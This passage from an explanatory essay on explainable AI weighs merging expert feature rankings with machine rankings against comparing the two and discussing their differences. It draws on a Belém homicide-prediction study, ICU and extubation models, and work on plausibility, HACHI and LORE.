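Merging all the explanations did about as well as using the best single one, which still helps an analyst who cannot tell which is best. Selecting explanations before merging them did better, but not in every case. On a second measure, based on how many predictions change after masking, the best single explanation of the everyday photographs scored 0.34, and no merged explanation scored below 0.37 (lower is better).

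Xu and colleagues found that independence mattered little when they trained separate models on separate parts of the data and merged their explanations. The results did not differ meaningfully from those for models trained on the same data. This is encouraging for merging, but it does not cover Belém, where six methods explain a single forest. Xu and colleagues note that explanations of one model are not independent. Four of the six Belém methods rank the same three features at the top. They could all be right about those features or they could share an error, and we cannot tell which from the lists alone. The experts may share errors too, because they have worked with the same state's security services.

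The requirement that all rankings estimate the same thing is harder to meet. The experts answered a question about homicide, while the methods measured how one forest depends on its features. A defender of merging could reply that the forest is usually right about homicides and must have picked up something real about them, so both groups are estimating, with errors, what matters for homicide. That gives the averaging argument some force, but the merged ranking then estimates what leads to homicides in Belém, and someone who wants to know how the forest works needs a different list. The selection procedure of Xu and colleagues does not solve this problem. They had no true ranking, so they measured distances from the merged ranking instead, and a set of lists can all be close to a merged ranking that is wrong.

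Averaging is easier to justify when the lists come from repeated runs of one procedure. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines models that build decision trees one after another and select more or less arbitrarily between features that carry the same information. It proposes training many models independently, computing SHAP values for each, and averaging them, so that the arbitrary choices cancel and correlated features share the credit. In the six-neighbourhood example, some models would rely on threats and others on assaults, and the average would credit both. Because the average describes what models trained on such data tend to use, it is less suitable for auditing the one model that a police department has installed.

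### Checking a merged ranking

Other researchers do not appear to have used ConeXi since the study, but merging machine rankings has become fairly common. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines SHAP with two other explanation methods, LIME and Anchor. It scores each method's explanation for complexity, fidelity to the model, and sensitivity, and gives the better ones more weight. ConeXi also weighted its rankings in 2022, but according to the user's preference instead of measured quality. The merged explanation is then tested in the same way as the individual ones, so the analyst can see whether merging improved anything.

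*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) studies fatty particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver. It ranks features by SHAP in three different models and takes each feature's median rank. One unusual ranking affects a median less than it affects a sum of points. The researchers used the merged ranking to choose features for smaller models, which gives it a practical use that they can test.

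These two procedures don't include rankings from experts, but both kinds of check would be possible in Belém, although Ribeiro Filho and colleagues report neither. An analyst could train one forest on the top ten features from the merged list, another on the methods' top ten and a third on the experts' top ten, then compare their accuracy on fresh data to see whether the experts' contribution helps to predict homicides. To find out whether the merged list describes the existing forest better than the methods' rankings do, she would have to test it on that forest, for example by shuffling the features the list ranks highest.

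## The case for comparing the two and discussing the differences

Other researchers would keep the experts' account and the machine's account separate and investigate where they differ. When threats rank highest in both, the analyst gains some reassurance but learns little about the model. When five packages list traffic damage and no expert does, the experts may have overlooked a warning sign, the forest may depend on a quirk of the records, the records may be faulty, or the two accounts may answer different questions. Each problem needs a different remedy, and an analyst who only averages the lists won't learn which one applies.

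A much-cited model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics faster and more aggressively, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Almost any doctor who read the rule would object to it, but she first has to see it separately from her own view.

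### Expert-Augmented Machine Learning

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) give the fullest example of this approach in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They asked clinicians to judge the rules inside a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, then looked for the causes of the largest disagreements between the clinicians and the model.

Their data covered 24,508 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, with 17 features such as age, heart rate and blood tests. An algorithm called RuleFit grew many small decision trees and turned each path through a tree into a rule, such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure under 80 and coma score under 10". From about 2,000 rules, it kept the 126 most useful for predicting death in hospital. On patients held back for testing, this readable model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who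 died and on those who survived) of 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then reviewed the rules in random order. For each rule, a web page showed the typical values of the patients who met it next to those of all patients. The clinicians judged on a five-point scale whether belonging to this group lowered or raised the risk of death, without seeing how many of its patients had died. The review took each clinician 41 minutes on average, about ten hours in total.

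Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' average judgement of risk and once by the share of patients who died, and subtracted one rank from the other. The two rankings were broadly similar. The widest gap where clinicians overestimated the risk was 49 places. By comparison, two unrelated rankings of 126 rules would differ by 42 places on average (calculated here). The researchers examined the six rules with the largest gaps in each direction.

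| Patients the rule describes | Rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, but otherwise in fair condition | 2 | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age alone |
| Reduced consciousness, lower heart rate | 3 | Too high | No specific cause identified |
| Very low coma score | 1 | Too high | The coma score was miscoded |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | 4 | Too low | Clinicians underestimated known risk factors |
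| High blood-oxygen ratio | 2 | Too low | The ratio stood in for being on a ventilator |

The coma score measures how a patient responds to speech and touch, and a low score normally means grave illness. Staff cannot assess it properly in an intubated patient, who has a breathing tube in the windpipe. The team that maintains the database confirmed that it gave these patients the lowest possible score. Gennatas and colleagues recovered the missing information from a later release of the data. Among non-intubated patients with a score under 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients. The clinicians had judged the score by its usual medical meaning, which the database's coding had changed.

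The blood-oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air she breathes, so a high value is normally a good sign. More than half the patients had no recorded value, and each missing value was replaced with the average, 332.6. The two contested rules applied only above 342 and 337, so only patients with a real measurement could meet them. About 60% of patients with a measurement were intubated, against 6% of those without one. Above the lower threshold, 13% of intubated patients and 4.6% of the others died, which gives the rule's overall death rate of about 10%. The clinicians' low estimate was right for patients breathing without a tube. Intubation was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that distorts the relation between a feature and the outcome.

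This ratio was also the most important feature overall, both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' answers. Two feature rankings of the kind merged in Belém would therefore both have put the ratio first, even though the clinicians were thinking of physiology and the forest was using the ratio to detect which patients were on ventilators. The fault was discovered only because the clinicians judged specific groups of patients.

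The researchers attributed six of the twelve extreme disagreements to clinicians' misjudgements and three to problems in the data. A disagreement is therefore a reason to examine both the clinicians' judgement and the model, but it does not by itself justify overruling the model.

### Using the disagreements to change the model

Gennatas and colleagues also removed rules from the model, starting with those on which clinicians and the data disagreed most. They tested the resulting models on three groups of patients: those held back from the original data, the same patients after the database team rebuilt its tables, which changed some values, and new patients treated between 2008 and 2012.

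On the held-back patients, removing rules only made predictions worse. On the rebuilt and the newer records, removing the most contested rules improved predictions, but keeping only the 53 least contested rules lowered performance again. On the rebuilt records, models restricted to rules with little disagreement needed about 400 training patients to approach their best performance, while models with all the rules needed about 800.

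The advantage remained with 6,400 training patients. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, and report a p-value of 0.001. That value comes from repeated samples of one hospital's records, so it is weak evidence about other hospitals. The clinicians' judgements helped when the data had changed since training, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the rebuilt records for both training and testing.

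Perhaps removing any rules would have helped on changed data. A gentler version of the method partly answers this. It keeps every rule but shrinks the weights, adding to the model's error a penalty of

$$\lambda \sum_k \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k + 4 s_{\max}}\right) c_k^2$$

where *c*ₖ is the weight of rule *k*, Δₖ is the gap between its two ranks, *s*ₖ is the spread of the clinicians' answers, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest such spread. The setting λ shrinks all the weights, and γ shrinks the contested ones further, slightly less so where the clinicians disagreed among themselves. With γ at zero, the clinicians have no influence. On the rebuilt and newer records, values above zero improved the predictions, so the gain did not come from general shrinking alone.

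An analyst cannot choose these settings by testing on a random portion of the original data. That portion contains the same misleading patterns, so ignoring the clinicians will appear to work best. Gennatas and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on separate data, ideally from another institution.

Shrinking the contested rules is a way of merging, and it treats all disagreements alike. It penalises the urea rules, where the clinicians were wrong, along with the oxygen rules, where the model was wrong because the data were misleading. The better predictions are therefore evidence for using expert judgement as a filter. The evidence for discussing differences is the miscoded score and the hidden confounder, which people found by asking why the ranks differed.

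### A second hospital study

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to children on ventilators. Gennatas co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. The model predicts whether a child will have come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The researchers trained it on data from one children's intensive care unit and tested it on data from that unit and another. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists each spent about 20 minutes judging the model's 46 rules.

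| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Three most contested rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 |

The pattern matches the Boston result, but the gain in the other unit is small, and Digitale and colleagues call it "unlikely to be clinically meaningful". They had no spare data for deciding how many rules to remove, so they tried several numbers and reported all the results. The gain in the other unit was statistically significant when they removed one, three or five rules, but not when they removed seven or more, which also significantly worsened predictions in the first unit.

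The comparison revealed no major fault in the data. The most contested rule described children who had been intubated for only 12 hours. The clinicians gave them a better than average chance of coming off the ventilator successfully in the following 12 hours, but none of them did in the training data. In the two test sets, the shares who did were 0.2 and 0.4, so the rule was unreliable. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may also have misread it, taking 12 hours to be when doctors considered the child ready. They describe their explanations of the disagreements as speculation.

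Two studies show that comparison can expose serious faults and can also find none. How often it pays off is still unknown.

### Crimes that only the experts named

In Belém, the same approach would start with the crimes that appear on only one side's lists. The comparison is looser than in Boston, where clinicians and data both ranked the same groups of patients by risk of death. The Belém experts and packages answered different questions, so some differences may not involve a mistake. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues suggest that specialists study the crimes listed by only one side, but do not test why the other side left them out. The explanations and checks below are hypotheses.

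Four crimes appear on experts' lists but in no package's top ten: rape (five experts), physical aggression (four), rape of a vulnerable person (three) and marital conflict (two). An analyst should first look up where the packages rank these crimes among all 35 features, since a crime missing from the top ten could rank anywhere from eleventh to last.

| Possible explanation | How the difference would arise | Check |
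|---|---|---|
| Expert error | Experts chose grave crimes that do not in fact precede homicides | See whether homicides are more frequent after months with many such reports |
| Under-reporting | Many victims never go to the police, so the counts don't follow the real number of crimes | Compare the counts with hospital records or victim surveys |
| Correlated substitute | The forest gets the same information from another crime | Remove the likely substitutes, retrain, and see whether the crime moves up |
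| Knowledge the model lacks | The crime leads to particular kinds of killing, or takes years to do so | Predict killings by partners or relatives separately, over longer periods |

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues say these four crimes have a "high emotional nature", which is some evidence of expert error. An officer who has dealt with a rape case will not forget it, and may rank the crime by its gravity. If homicides are no more frequent after months with many reported rapes, the experts may be wrong, or the reports may be too incomplete to show a connection. Only a source outside the police can separate these two explanations. If homicides are more frequent after such months, the forest is more likely to be using a substitute, because the information is in the data and the forest can get it from other variables.

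The answer may differ from crime to crime. Physical aggression is close in meaning to bodily injury and fights, which several packages rank highly, so those features seem likely to be substituting for it. For the two rape categories, under-reporting is a serious possibility. Marital conflict may matter for killings within families, but the model predicts whether any homicide will occur in a neighbourhood. If most killings in Belém have other causes, even a strong warning sign for family killings would barely affect the model's accuracy.

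### Crimes that only the packages named

Nine crimes are in at least one package's top ten but on no expert's list. Five packages include traffic damage and abandonment of the home, and three include theft and "other atypical facts", a catch-all category. The remaining five are each in only one or two packages' top tens: fraud, slander, civil damage, disturbance of the peace, and "injury" (probably *injúria*, the Brazilian offence of insult, since bodily injury has its own entry).

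| Possible explanation | How the difference would arise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The feature is near the cut-off and reached the top ten by luck | Retrain with different random settings and see whether it stays |
| Stand-in for size | Larger neighbourhoods have more of every crime, including homicide | Add population to the model, and compare each neighbourhood with its own average |
| Shortcut | The count reflects how a police station files its reports | Test the model on a later year and on neighbourhoods left out of training |
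| Expert oversight | The crime is a real warning sign that the experts did not consider | If the feature survives the other checks, examine case files with the experts |

An expert may also have left out theft because the form allowed only ten crimes and she considered it the eleventh most important. Asking her would show whether this was the reason.

Population size looks like a strong candidate to explain why traffic damage and theft are important in the model, which has no direct information about how many people live in a neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods with more people have more collisions and thefts, and they would have more homicides even if each resident's risk were the same everywhere. If this is the explanation, the importance of traffic damage should fall sharply once the model includes population. A second test is to compare months within the same neighbourhood. If homicides are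 no more likely after months with unusually many collisions for that neighbourhood, traffic damage only helps the model distinguish between neighbourhoods.

A stand-in for size can still predict well, and becomes a shortcut only when the reason it works no longer holds in use. If the police began to accept reports of minor collisions online, for instance, collision counts could jump with no change in the risk of homicide. The accuracy figures for Belém would not reveal this weakness. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues divided the rows into sevenths, each with a similar share of homicides, so the same neighbourhood or year could appear in both the training and test data. The test data can therefore contain the same quirks as the training data, a weakness that Gennatas and colleagues warn about.

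Abandonment of the home could connect the two groups of unshared crimes. If the label translates *abandono do lar*, it refers to a spouse leaving the family home, and a rise in such reports may reflect the marital conflict that two experts listed. The experts and the packages would then have picked up the same problem, but a count of shared features would show two disagreements. The analyst could test this by combining reports of abandonment and marital conflict into one feature.

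### Crimes on both sides' lists

The Boston oxygen ratio is a reason to examine some shared features as well. Five packages and all six experts include earlier homicides, but the reasons may differ. An expert may be thinking of revenge, where one killing provokes another within weeks. The forest may only be identifying neighbourhoods where homicides are frequent all year. The comparison with each neighbourhood's own average would help here too, since revenge should temporarily raise the risk above that average.

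If revenge is the reason, the police might send mediators to the families after a killing. But if the feature only marks violent neighbourhoods, a recent killing adds little to what the officers already know.

### What discussion adds about context

A police report begins when someone contacts the police or the police find something, and an officer then files it under a category. Different officers might file the same violent quarrel between spouses as a marital conflict, a threat or a bodily injury. Drug trafficking rarely has a victim who complains, so the number of reports may reflect where the police search. People who take reports can describe these habits, which a feature ranking does not show.

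Medical records show how much such human choices can matter. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* describes models trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. One model used demographic data, admission information and first-day charges to predict deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results for full medical records. Doctors' orders on the first day are evidently a strong indication of how ill they think the patient is. A crime model could similarly learn where the police already expect trouble. If patrols then followed its predictions and recorded more crime in the same places, retraining the model on those records would strengthen the pattern.

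The choice of participants affects which explanations come up. In Belém, the state's public-security administration supplied the data and named the experts, all police officers or security officials. Those who worked with crime statistics already knew the data, so their expectations may partly repeat patterns in the same records. No residents, health workers or staff of women's services took part, and the list of professions does not mention investigators from the civil police, who handle homicide cases. Any of these groups might know whether rape is missing from the packages' lists because few victims report it.

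Discussion can also establish what the prediction is for. A commander in Belém deciding where to send patrols might accept traffic damage as a stand-in for a neighbourhood's size, although the model would then mostly send her to neighbourhoods she already knows are large. An official planning a prevention programme needs causes she can act on, and reducing collisions is unlikely to prevent killings. Digitale and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Doctors want to know how soon a child could safely come off the ventilator, but the model mainly predicts when doctors choose to remove the tube.

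### Which explanations people want when the output surprises them

The case for comparison assumes that people need a different kind of explanation when the model departs from their expectations. Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested this in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021). They showed 181 participants the outputs of a program that sorts texts into categories, along with one of two kinds of explanation. A factual explanation gives the reasons for an output, and a counterfactual one explains why the program produced this output instead of another. For neighbourhood D in the invented table, a factual explanation would be that there were some threats and many robberies. A counterfactual one would be that the model would have predicted no homicide if there had been few robberies.

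Riveiro and Thill expected factual explanations to suit outputs that matched people's expectations and counterfactual explanations to suit outputs that did not. Factual explanations did suit the expected outputs. Neither kind seemed appropriate for unexpected outputs, although the counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what people needed.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) then asked people which explanation they would prefer. When the output matched expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred a factual one. When it did not, preferences varied. Participants who chose from a list agreed less with one another. Riveiro (2024) reports in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* that 55 people answered in their own words. They slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the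 program's internal workings led to the output.

These results give some support to comparing the two, because the same explanation did not serve people equally well in both situations. They also suggest that a list of important features, which is close to a factual explanation, may be least helpful when an expert disagrees with the model. For example, a detective surprised to see traffic damage on the list already knows that the model uses it and is likely to ask how.

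The results of these experiments may not carry over to Belém, however. The participants judged single outputs of a text classifier, not rankings from a model in their own profession. Riveiro also states the first experiment's hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions, so an unexpected output there meant that the program had made a mistake. In Belém or Boston, it may mean that the expert is mistaken. The explanations people prefer also may not help them find errors. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a follow-up project that includes case studies with clinicians and teachers, who are closer to the experts discussed here.

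### Can experts explain away any difference?

Experts can usually think of a reason for any result. If traffic damage ranks highly, an officer might say that busy roads bring strangers together and lead to fights, but if it ranks last, he might say that collisions have nothing to do with murder. Both explanations sound sensible, but the analyst learns nothing about the forest from either. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, makes the problem worse. Everyone can then leave a discussion satisfied without having found a fault in the data.

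Digitale and colleagues' explanation of their most contested rule is open to this objection. It is plausible, but they did not test whether the clinicians had misread the 12 hours. Gennatas and colleagues also thought of their explanation after seeing the disagreements, but they then tested it in ways that could have shown it was wrong. The database team could have denied the miscoding, or the death rates could have been the same with and without a breathing tube.

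Proponents of comparison can reply that both the expectations and the checks should be recorded before anyone sees the machine's results. Besides the order of the crimes, the Belém form could have asked each expert why a crime matters, whether more of it should raise or lower the risk, and how sure she is. The analyst would write down which check applies to each kind of difference and what result would count. For example, she might decide to treat a feature as a stand-in for size if adding population to the model removes more than half of the feature's importance. If traffic damage failed that check, an officer's explanation about busy roads would not change the result.

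Analysts cannot plan a test for every explanation in advance. Probably nobody in San Francisco predicted how a database in Boston recorded the coma scores of intubated patients. When an explanation first comes up in discussion, the analyst can still write down how to test it before running the test, and use data that did not suggest the explanation. In Belém, that data could be police reports from 2019 or later.

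The analyst also has to limit the number of checks. Thirteen unshared crimes with four possible explanations each make 52 checks, and at the customary 5% threshold two or three would be positive by chance (calculated here). She could sensibly start with the differences that most experts or most packages share, which in Belém are rape, physical aggression, traffic damage and abandonment of the home. She could also include one invented difference, such as a false report that noise pollution ranks third, and tell the experts afterwards that it was invented. If they explain it as readily as the real differences, their explanations of the real ones deserve little weight until a check supports them.

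## The case for keeping expectations out of the explanation

An explanation of a model describes that model, so only the model's behaviour can make the explanation right or wrong. The six Belém experts, for instance, answered a question about homicide, not about the random forest. Their answers show what they believe and may contain information about homicide, but they are not evidence about the random forest. People who would keep expectations out of the explanation are happy to consult experts, but they object to letting the experts' answers change the explanation.

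*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compares an explanation method to a telescope or a microscope, which shows what is there whether or not the observer expects it. On this view, an expert's expectations should not be averaged into an explanation of a model, just as an astronomer who expected a planet to have rings would not add them to the photograph.

### A shortcut that drops down the list

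Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict from patient records whether a lesion is malignant. The hospital scans its most serious cases on one machine, so the scanner's ID predicts malignancy well. The ID is a shortcut, because it will stop predicting malignancy once the hospital reassigns its machines. Three explanation methods all rank scanner ID first, lesion size second and age third. Three experts who have not seen these results all rank lesion size first, age second and family history third. An analyst merges the six lists, giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third, as ConeXi does with a cut-off of three.

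| Feature | Points from methods | Points from experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Scanner ID | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Age | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Family history | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The methods agree that the model relies most on the scanner, and we assume here that they are right. In the merged ranking, scanner ID drops to second, tied with age. Family history enters the list although no method ranked it in the top three. If the analyst consulted six experts instead of three, scanner ID would fall to third, and with ten it would come last, at 9 points to family history's 10. The model is the same in every case, so consulting more experts makes its fault harder to see in the merged list.

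Those who favour merging can fairly reply that it doesn't conceal the shortcut if the separate columns stay beside the total, as they do in the Belém study's chart. A reader who sees 9 points from the methods and none from the experts would surely ask about the scanner. But that reader finds the fault by comparing the two columns, and would find it just as easily without the total. The total may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding which features a hospital should record with most care. However, it doesn't describe this model, and it is the column most likely to be copied into a summary for managers.

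### Six reasons for valuing plausibility

Merging a machine's ranking with the experts' own makes the ranking more plausible to them but doesn't change the model. This is an improvement only if plausibility is valuable for its own sake. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examines six reasons for thinking that it is.

People may value plausible explanations because they are easier to understand. They often are, according to the article, but an implausible explanation can be easy to understand too. In the article's example, a program that distinguishes bees from flies highlights part of a photograph, and a caption says that it relied on the flower. This explanation is implausible because people don't identify a bee by its flower, but it is easy to follow and shows that the program has learned a shortcut. A developer who selected explanations for their plausibility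 would discard it.

The article uses a causal diagram to dispute a second claim, that plausible explanations make a model more transparent. In the diagram, plausibility and faithfulness both depend on the explanation, but plausibility also depends on what people think, and faithfulness on the model. Once we have the explanation, its plausibility should therefore give us no further information about its faithfulness. This holds only if nothing else connects people's views with the model. But a detective and an accurate forest have both learned from crime in the same city, so her views may well be evidence of what the forest uses. The claim of independence is therefore too strong, though plausibility is still no substitute for a test of faithfulness.

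Trust is the reason with the most at stake. A plausible explanation makes people more willing to accept a prediction, including a wrong one. The article calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading, and shows what such explanations do to a person and a model working together. Suppose that a doctor accepts the model's answer with probability *p* and otherwise relies on her own judgement. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right, and only plausibility affects her acceptance, the accuracy of the pair is

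$$a_{\text{team}} = p\,a_{\text{model}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{doctor}}$$

If a doctor accepts a model's right and wrong answers equally often, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and her own, so it can never exceed the better of the two. If the model is right 80% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and she accepts 90% of the model's answers, the pair is right 79% of the time. If explanations of wrong answers looked less convincing, so that she accepted 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, the pair would be right 87% of the time (calculated here, assuming that she is as accurate on the cases where she overrules the model as on the rest). An explanation helps her when it is more plausible for right answers than for wrong ones, and making all explanations more plausible does not create that difference.

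The evidence that plausibility affects acceptance comes from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with a model's help. They rated how closely each explanation matched their clinical judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.5 where their final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 where it did not, and the difference remained after adjusting for how easy each case was. However, the surgeons made a first diagnosis before they saw the model's, and those who had already reached the same answer would probably find the explanation convincing for that reason. The data cannot distinguish them from surgeons whom the explanation persuaded.

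The article also reports that among 16 explanation methods applied to brain scans, those with more plausible explanations on average produced more misleading ones. This correlation is close to inevitable because all 16 methods explained the same predictions. A method that makes explanations more plausible overall will also make explanations of wrong predictions more plausible. The correlation would be low only if the extra plausibility went mainly to explanations of right predictions. Earlier work by the same researchers found mixed evidence that this happens. In two medical tasks, they found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions, but in one they found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality.

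People also value plausibility because they judge one another's explanations by it. If a colleague gives a sensible reason for a diagnosis, we take it as a sign that the diagnosis is sound. According to the article, this habit can fail with software because a model's developers have usually done nothing to make convincing explanations go with correct predictions. The same habit leads researchers to treat human explanations as the correct answers that a method should reproduce. A doctor's diagnosis can serve as the correct label for a prediction, but whether an explanation of a model is correct depends on how the model works.

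The remaining reason is that plausible explanations may show that a model has learned sensible features. The article concedes that the model may improve if developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations resemble human ones. But adjusting only the explanation teaches the model nothing and makes misleading explanations more likely. Merging expert rankings into the explanation of an already trained forest changes only the explanation.

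The lists can still be compared. The article proposes using plausibility as a signal, for example by checking whether implausible explanations tend to occur where a model is biased. This can only work if the explanations have not already been adjusted to look plausible.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who consult no experts also disagree about whether an explanation should describe the model or the world. Their dispute concerns Shapley values, which have two versions that differ in how they treat features whose values are not yet known. The conditional version, used for the six-neighbourhood example at the start, averages over recorded cases that share the known values. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlations between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*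 (2026) notes that the interventional version is usually called "true to the model", because it credits only features that the model uses, and the conditional version "true to the data".

The two versions give different results for the six neighbourhoods, where the model ignores assaults.

| Feature | Conditional | Interventional (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Assaults | 0.19 | 0 |
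| Robberies | 0.17 | 0.17 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the opposing positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk. They point out that the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur and can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. A police department that plans to change how it records assaults wants to know whether the predictions will shift, and the interventional value of zero correctly shows that they won't. A researcher looking for warning signs in the crime records would want to know that assaults carry the same information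 as threats.

One reason to leave a detective's knowledge out of an explanation, even one that describes the data as well as the model, is that the result would otherwise depend on which detective answered. The invented detective ranked assaults first, and the conditional values also give assaults a share of the credit, but those values come entirely from the model's outputs and the recorded cases. Two analysts with the same model and data will therefore get the same result. Still, this debate shows that an analyst has to choose a question before she can read anything off a model. Experts can reasonably help with that choice, because they know which decisions depend on the answer.

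### Putting expertise into the data

If the scanner model relies on a shortcut, the hospital should remove the scanner ID from the data and retrain the model. An expert's objection to the scanner then improves the model itself, and the next explanation will show the improvement without having to be adjusted. In Belém, an officer who knows that one police station files its reports unreliably could have that station's records corrected or left out.

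Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, tried a procedure of this kind, called HACHI, at the University of California, San Francisco. A large language model reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers them for every patient. A program then fits a linear model to the answers. Clinicians and data scientists examine the questions, their weights and the wrong predictions, and change the instructions or the data for the next round. The finished model is short enough to read, so it needs no separate explanation method.

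One model predicts brain injury in children who come to the emergency department after a blow to the head. The team began with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and limited the model to five questions.

| Round | What the team had changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.92 |
| 2 | Removed children with earlier scan results; required questions about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
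| 3 | Required each weight to have the expected sign | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two hospital sites equal weight | 0.91 |

The first model scored highest but was the least usable. One of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors normally learn only from a scan. The team looked into this and found that many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned the coma score, which reflects how staff write notes more than how ill the child is. Merging the experts' expectations into a ranking of the five questions would have moved both of these questions down the list but left them in the model.

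After the third round, the team found that the AUC was 0.93 at one site and 0.71 at the other, which had contributed a quarter of the patients. Weighting the sites equally raised the lower figure to 0.80 without reducing the higher one. No ranking of features would have shown the difference between the sites. The standard rule for such children reached 0.75 on the same notes, though its designers aimed to miss as few injuries as possible rather than to maximise AUC.

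The other model predicts kidney injury after surgery. Its AUC was 0.60 in the first round, and the team noticed that the instructions covered only the patient, not the type of operation. The AUC rose to 0.70 with operations included, and then to 0.73 with more precise questions. On patients from a later period, the AUCs for the three rounds were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The team could see the original test results after every round and may have unintentionally tuned the model to them, so the later-period results are the best evidence that the experts' contribution was real. A longer automatic search does not seem to explain the gain either, since Feng and colleagues found no significant benefit from more search steps within a round.

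They also compared HACHI with a model built from a one-off list of risk factors. That model scored 0.88 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury. The list came wholly or partly from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, so the comparison doesn't show how well a clinician's own list would do. All the results come from past records at one institution. Members of the research team supplied the clinical judgement, which took them one to two hours per round. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) says that tests in real clinical settings are still to come.

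The third round for brain injury comes close to using plausibility as a criterion. In the second model, a normal coma score in children aged two or older raised the predicted risk, which contradicted clinical intuition. The team told the program to accept a question only if its weight had the sign that the language model expected. The AUC stayed at 0.90, but the rule removed the surprising result without explaining it. The same rule would have stopped the pneumonia model described earlier from lowering the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. That would have protected those patients, but nobody would have learned that the pattern came from their faster treatment.

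### Putting expertise into the cases used for explaining

Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, use expert knowledge twice, first to prepare the features and then to choose the artificial cases an explanation is based on. In one of their two studies, they classified the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-west France. They cut each vessel's track into three-hour episodes and, following expert reasoning, described each episode by nine features, such as the vessel's median speed, how much it turned and its distance from a port. A random forest sorted the episodes into six types, including trawling and anchoring, with 98% accuracy. That figure may slightly overstate how well the features work, because the experts labelled the episodes after looking at clusters formed from those same features.

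Cappuccio and colleagues explained individual predictions with LORE, which invents many similar cases, records what the model predicts for each, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree gives a rule for the prediction and further rules for what would change it. If the invented cases are impossible, such as a vessel whose minimum speed exceeds its median speed, the rule may describe behaviour that the model never shows in practice. They therefore wrote a generator that keeps the speeds in order and concentrates its changes on the features that matter for the predicted type of movement.

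| Vessel study | Random generator | Expert-informed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the original case | 119 | 2.2 |
| Difference from the training data (energy distance) | 112 | 13.6 |
| End points of the explanation tree, one example | 153 | 3 |
| Features used by that tree | 9 | 2 |

The invented vessel movements were far more realistic. In the researchers' other study, which predicted levels of COVID-19 in 52 Spanish provinces from the previous six weeks of infections and travel, the expert-informed cases were no closer to the original case than random ones. They were also less like the training data, with an energy distance of 1.75 against 0.38 for the random cases.

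Cappuccio and colleagues had expected better cases to yield more accurate and meaningful explanations, but report that this "was not confirmed". The rules became shorter but not necessarily better. An epidemiologist could make little sense of one COVID-19 rule, which predicted the second-highest level of infections if the level had not been the second-highest two weeks earlier and had not been the highest six weeks earlier. The researchers attribute this to the explanation method, which looks for the fewest conditions that separate the cases and ignores how the features depend on one another.

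The study also shows how hard it is to keep expectations out altogether. The constraint that a vessel's minimum speed cannot exceed its median is a fact, and it only stops the program from testing the model on impossible vessels. But the general procedure also lets experts mark features as important, and the generator then changes those features more often. A feature that hardly varies among the invented cases is unlikely to appear in the resulting rule. An expert who considered the scanner irrelevant could therefore keep it out of the explanation even if the model depends on it. The vessel study took these priorities from decision trees fitted to the data, which avoids relying on opinion, but any analyst who takes them from experts should also run the explanation without them.

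### Editing the model

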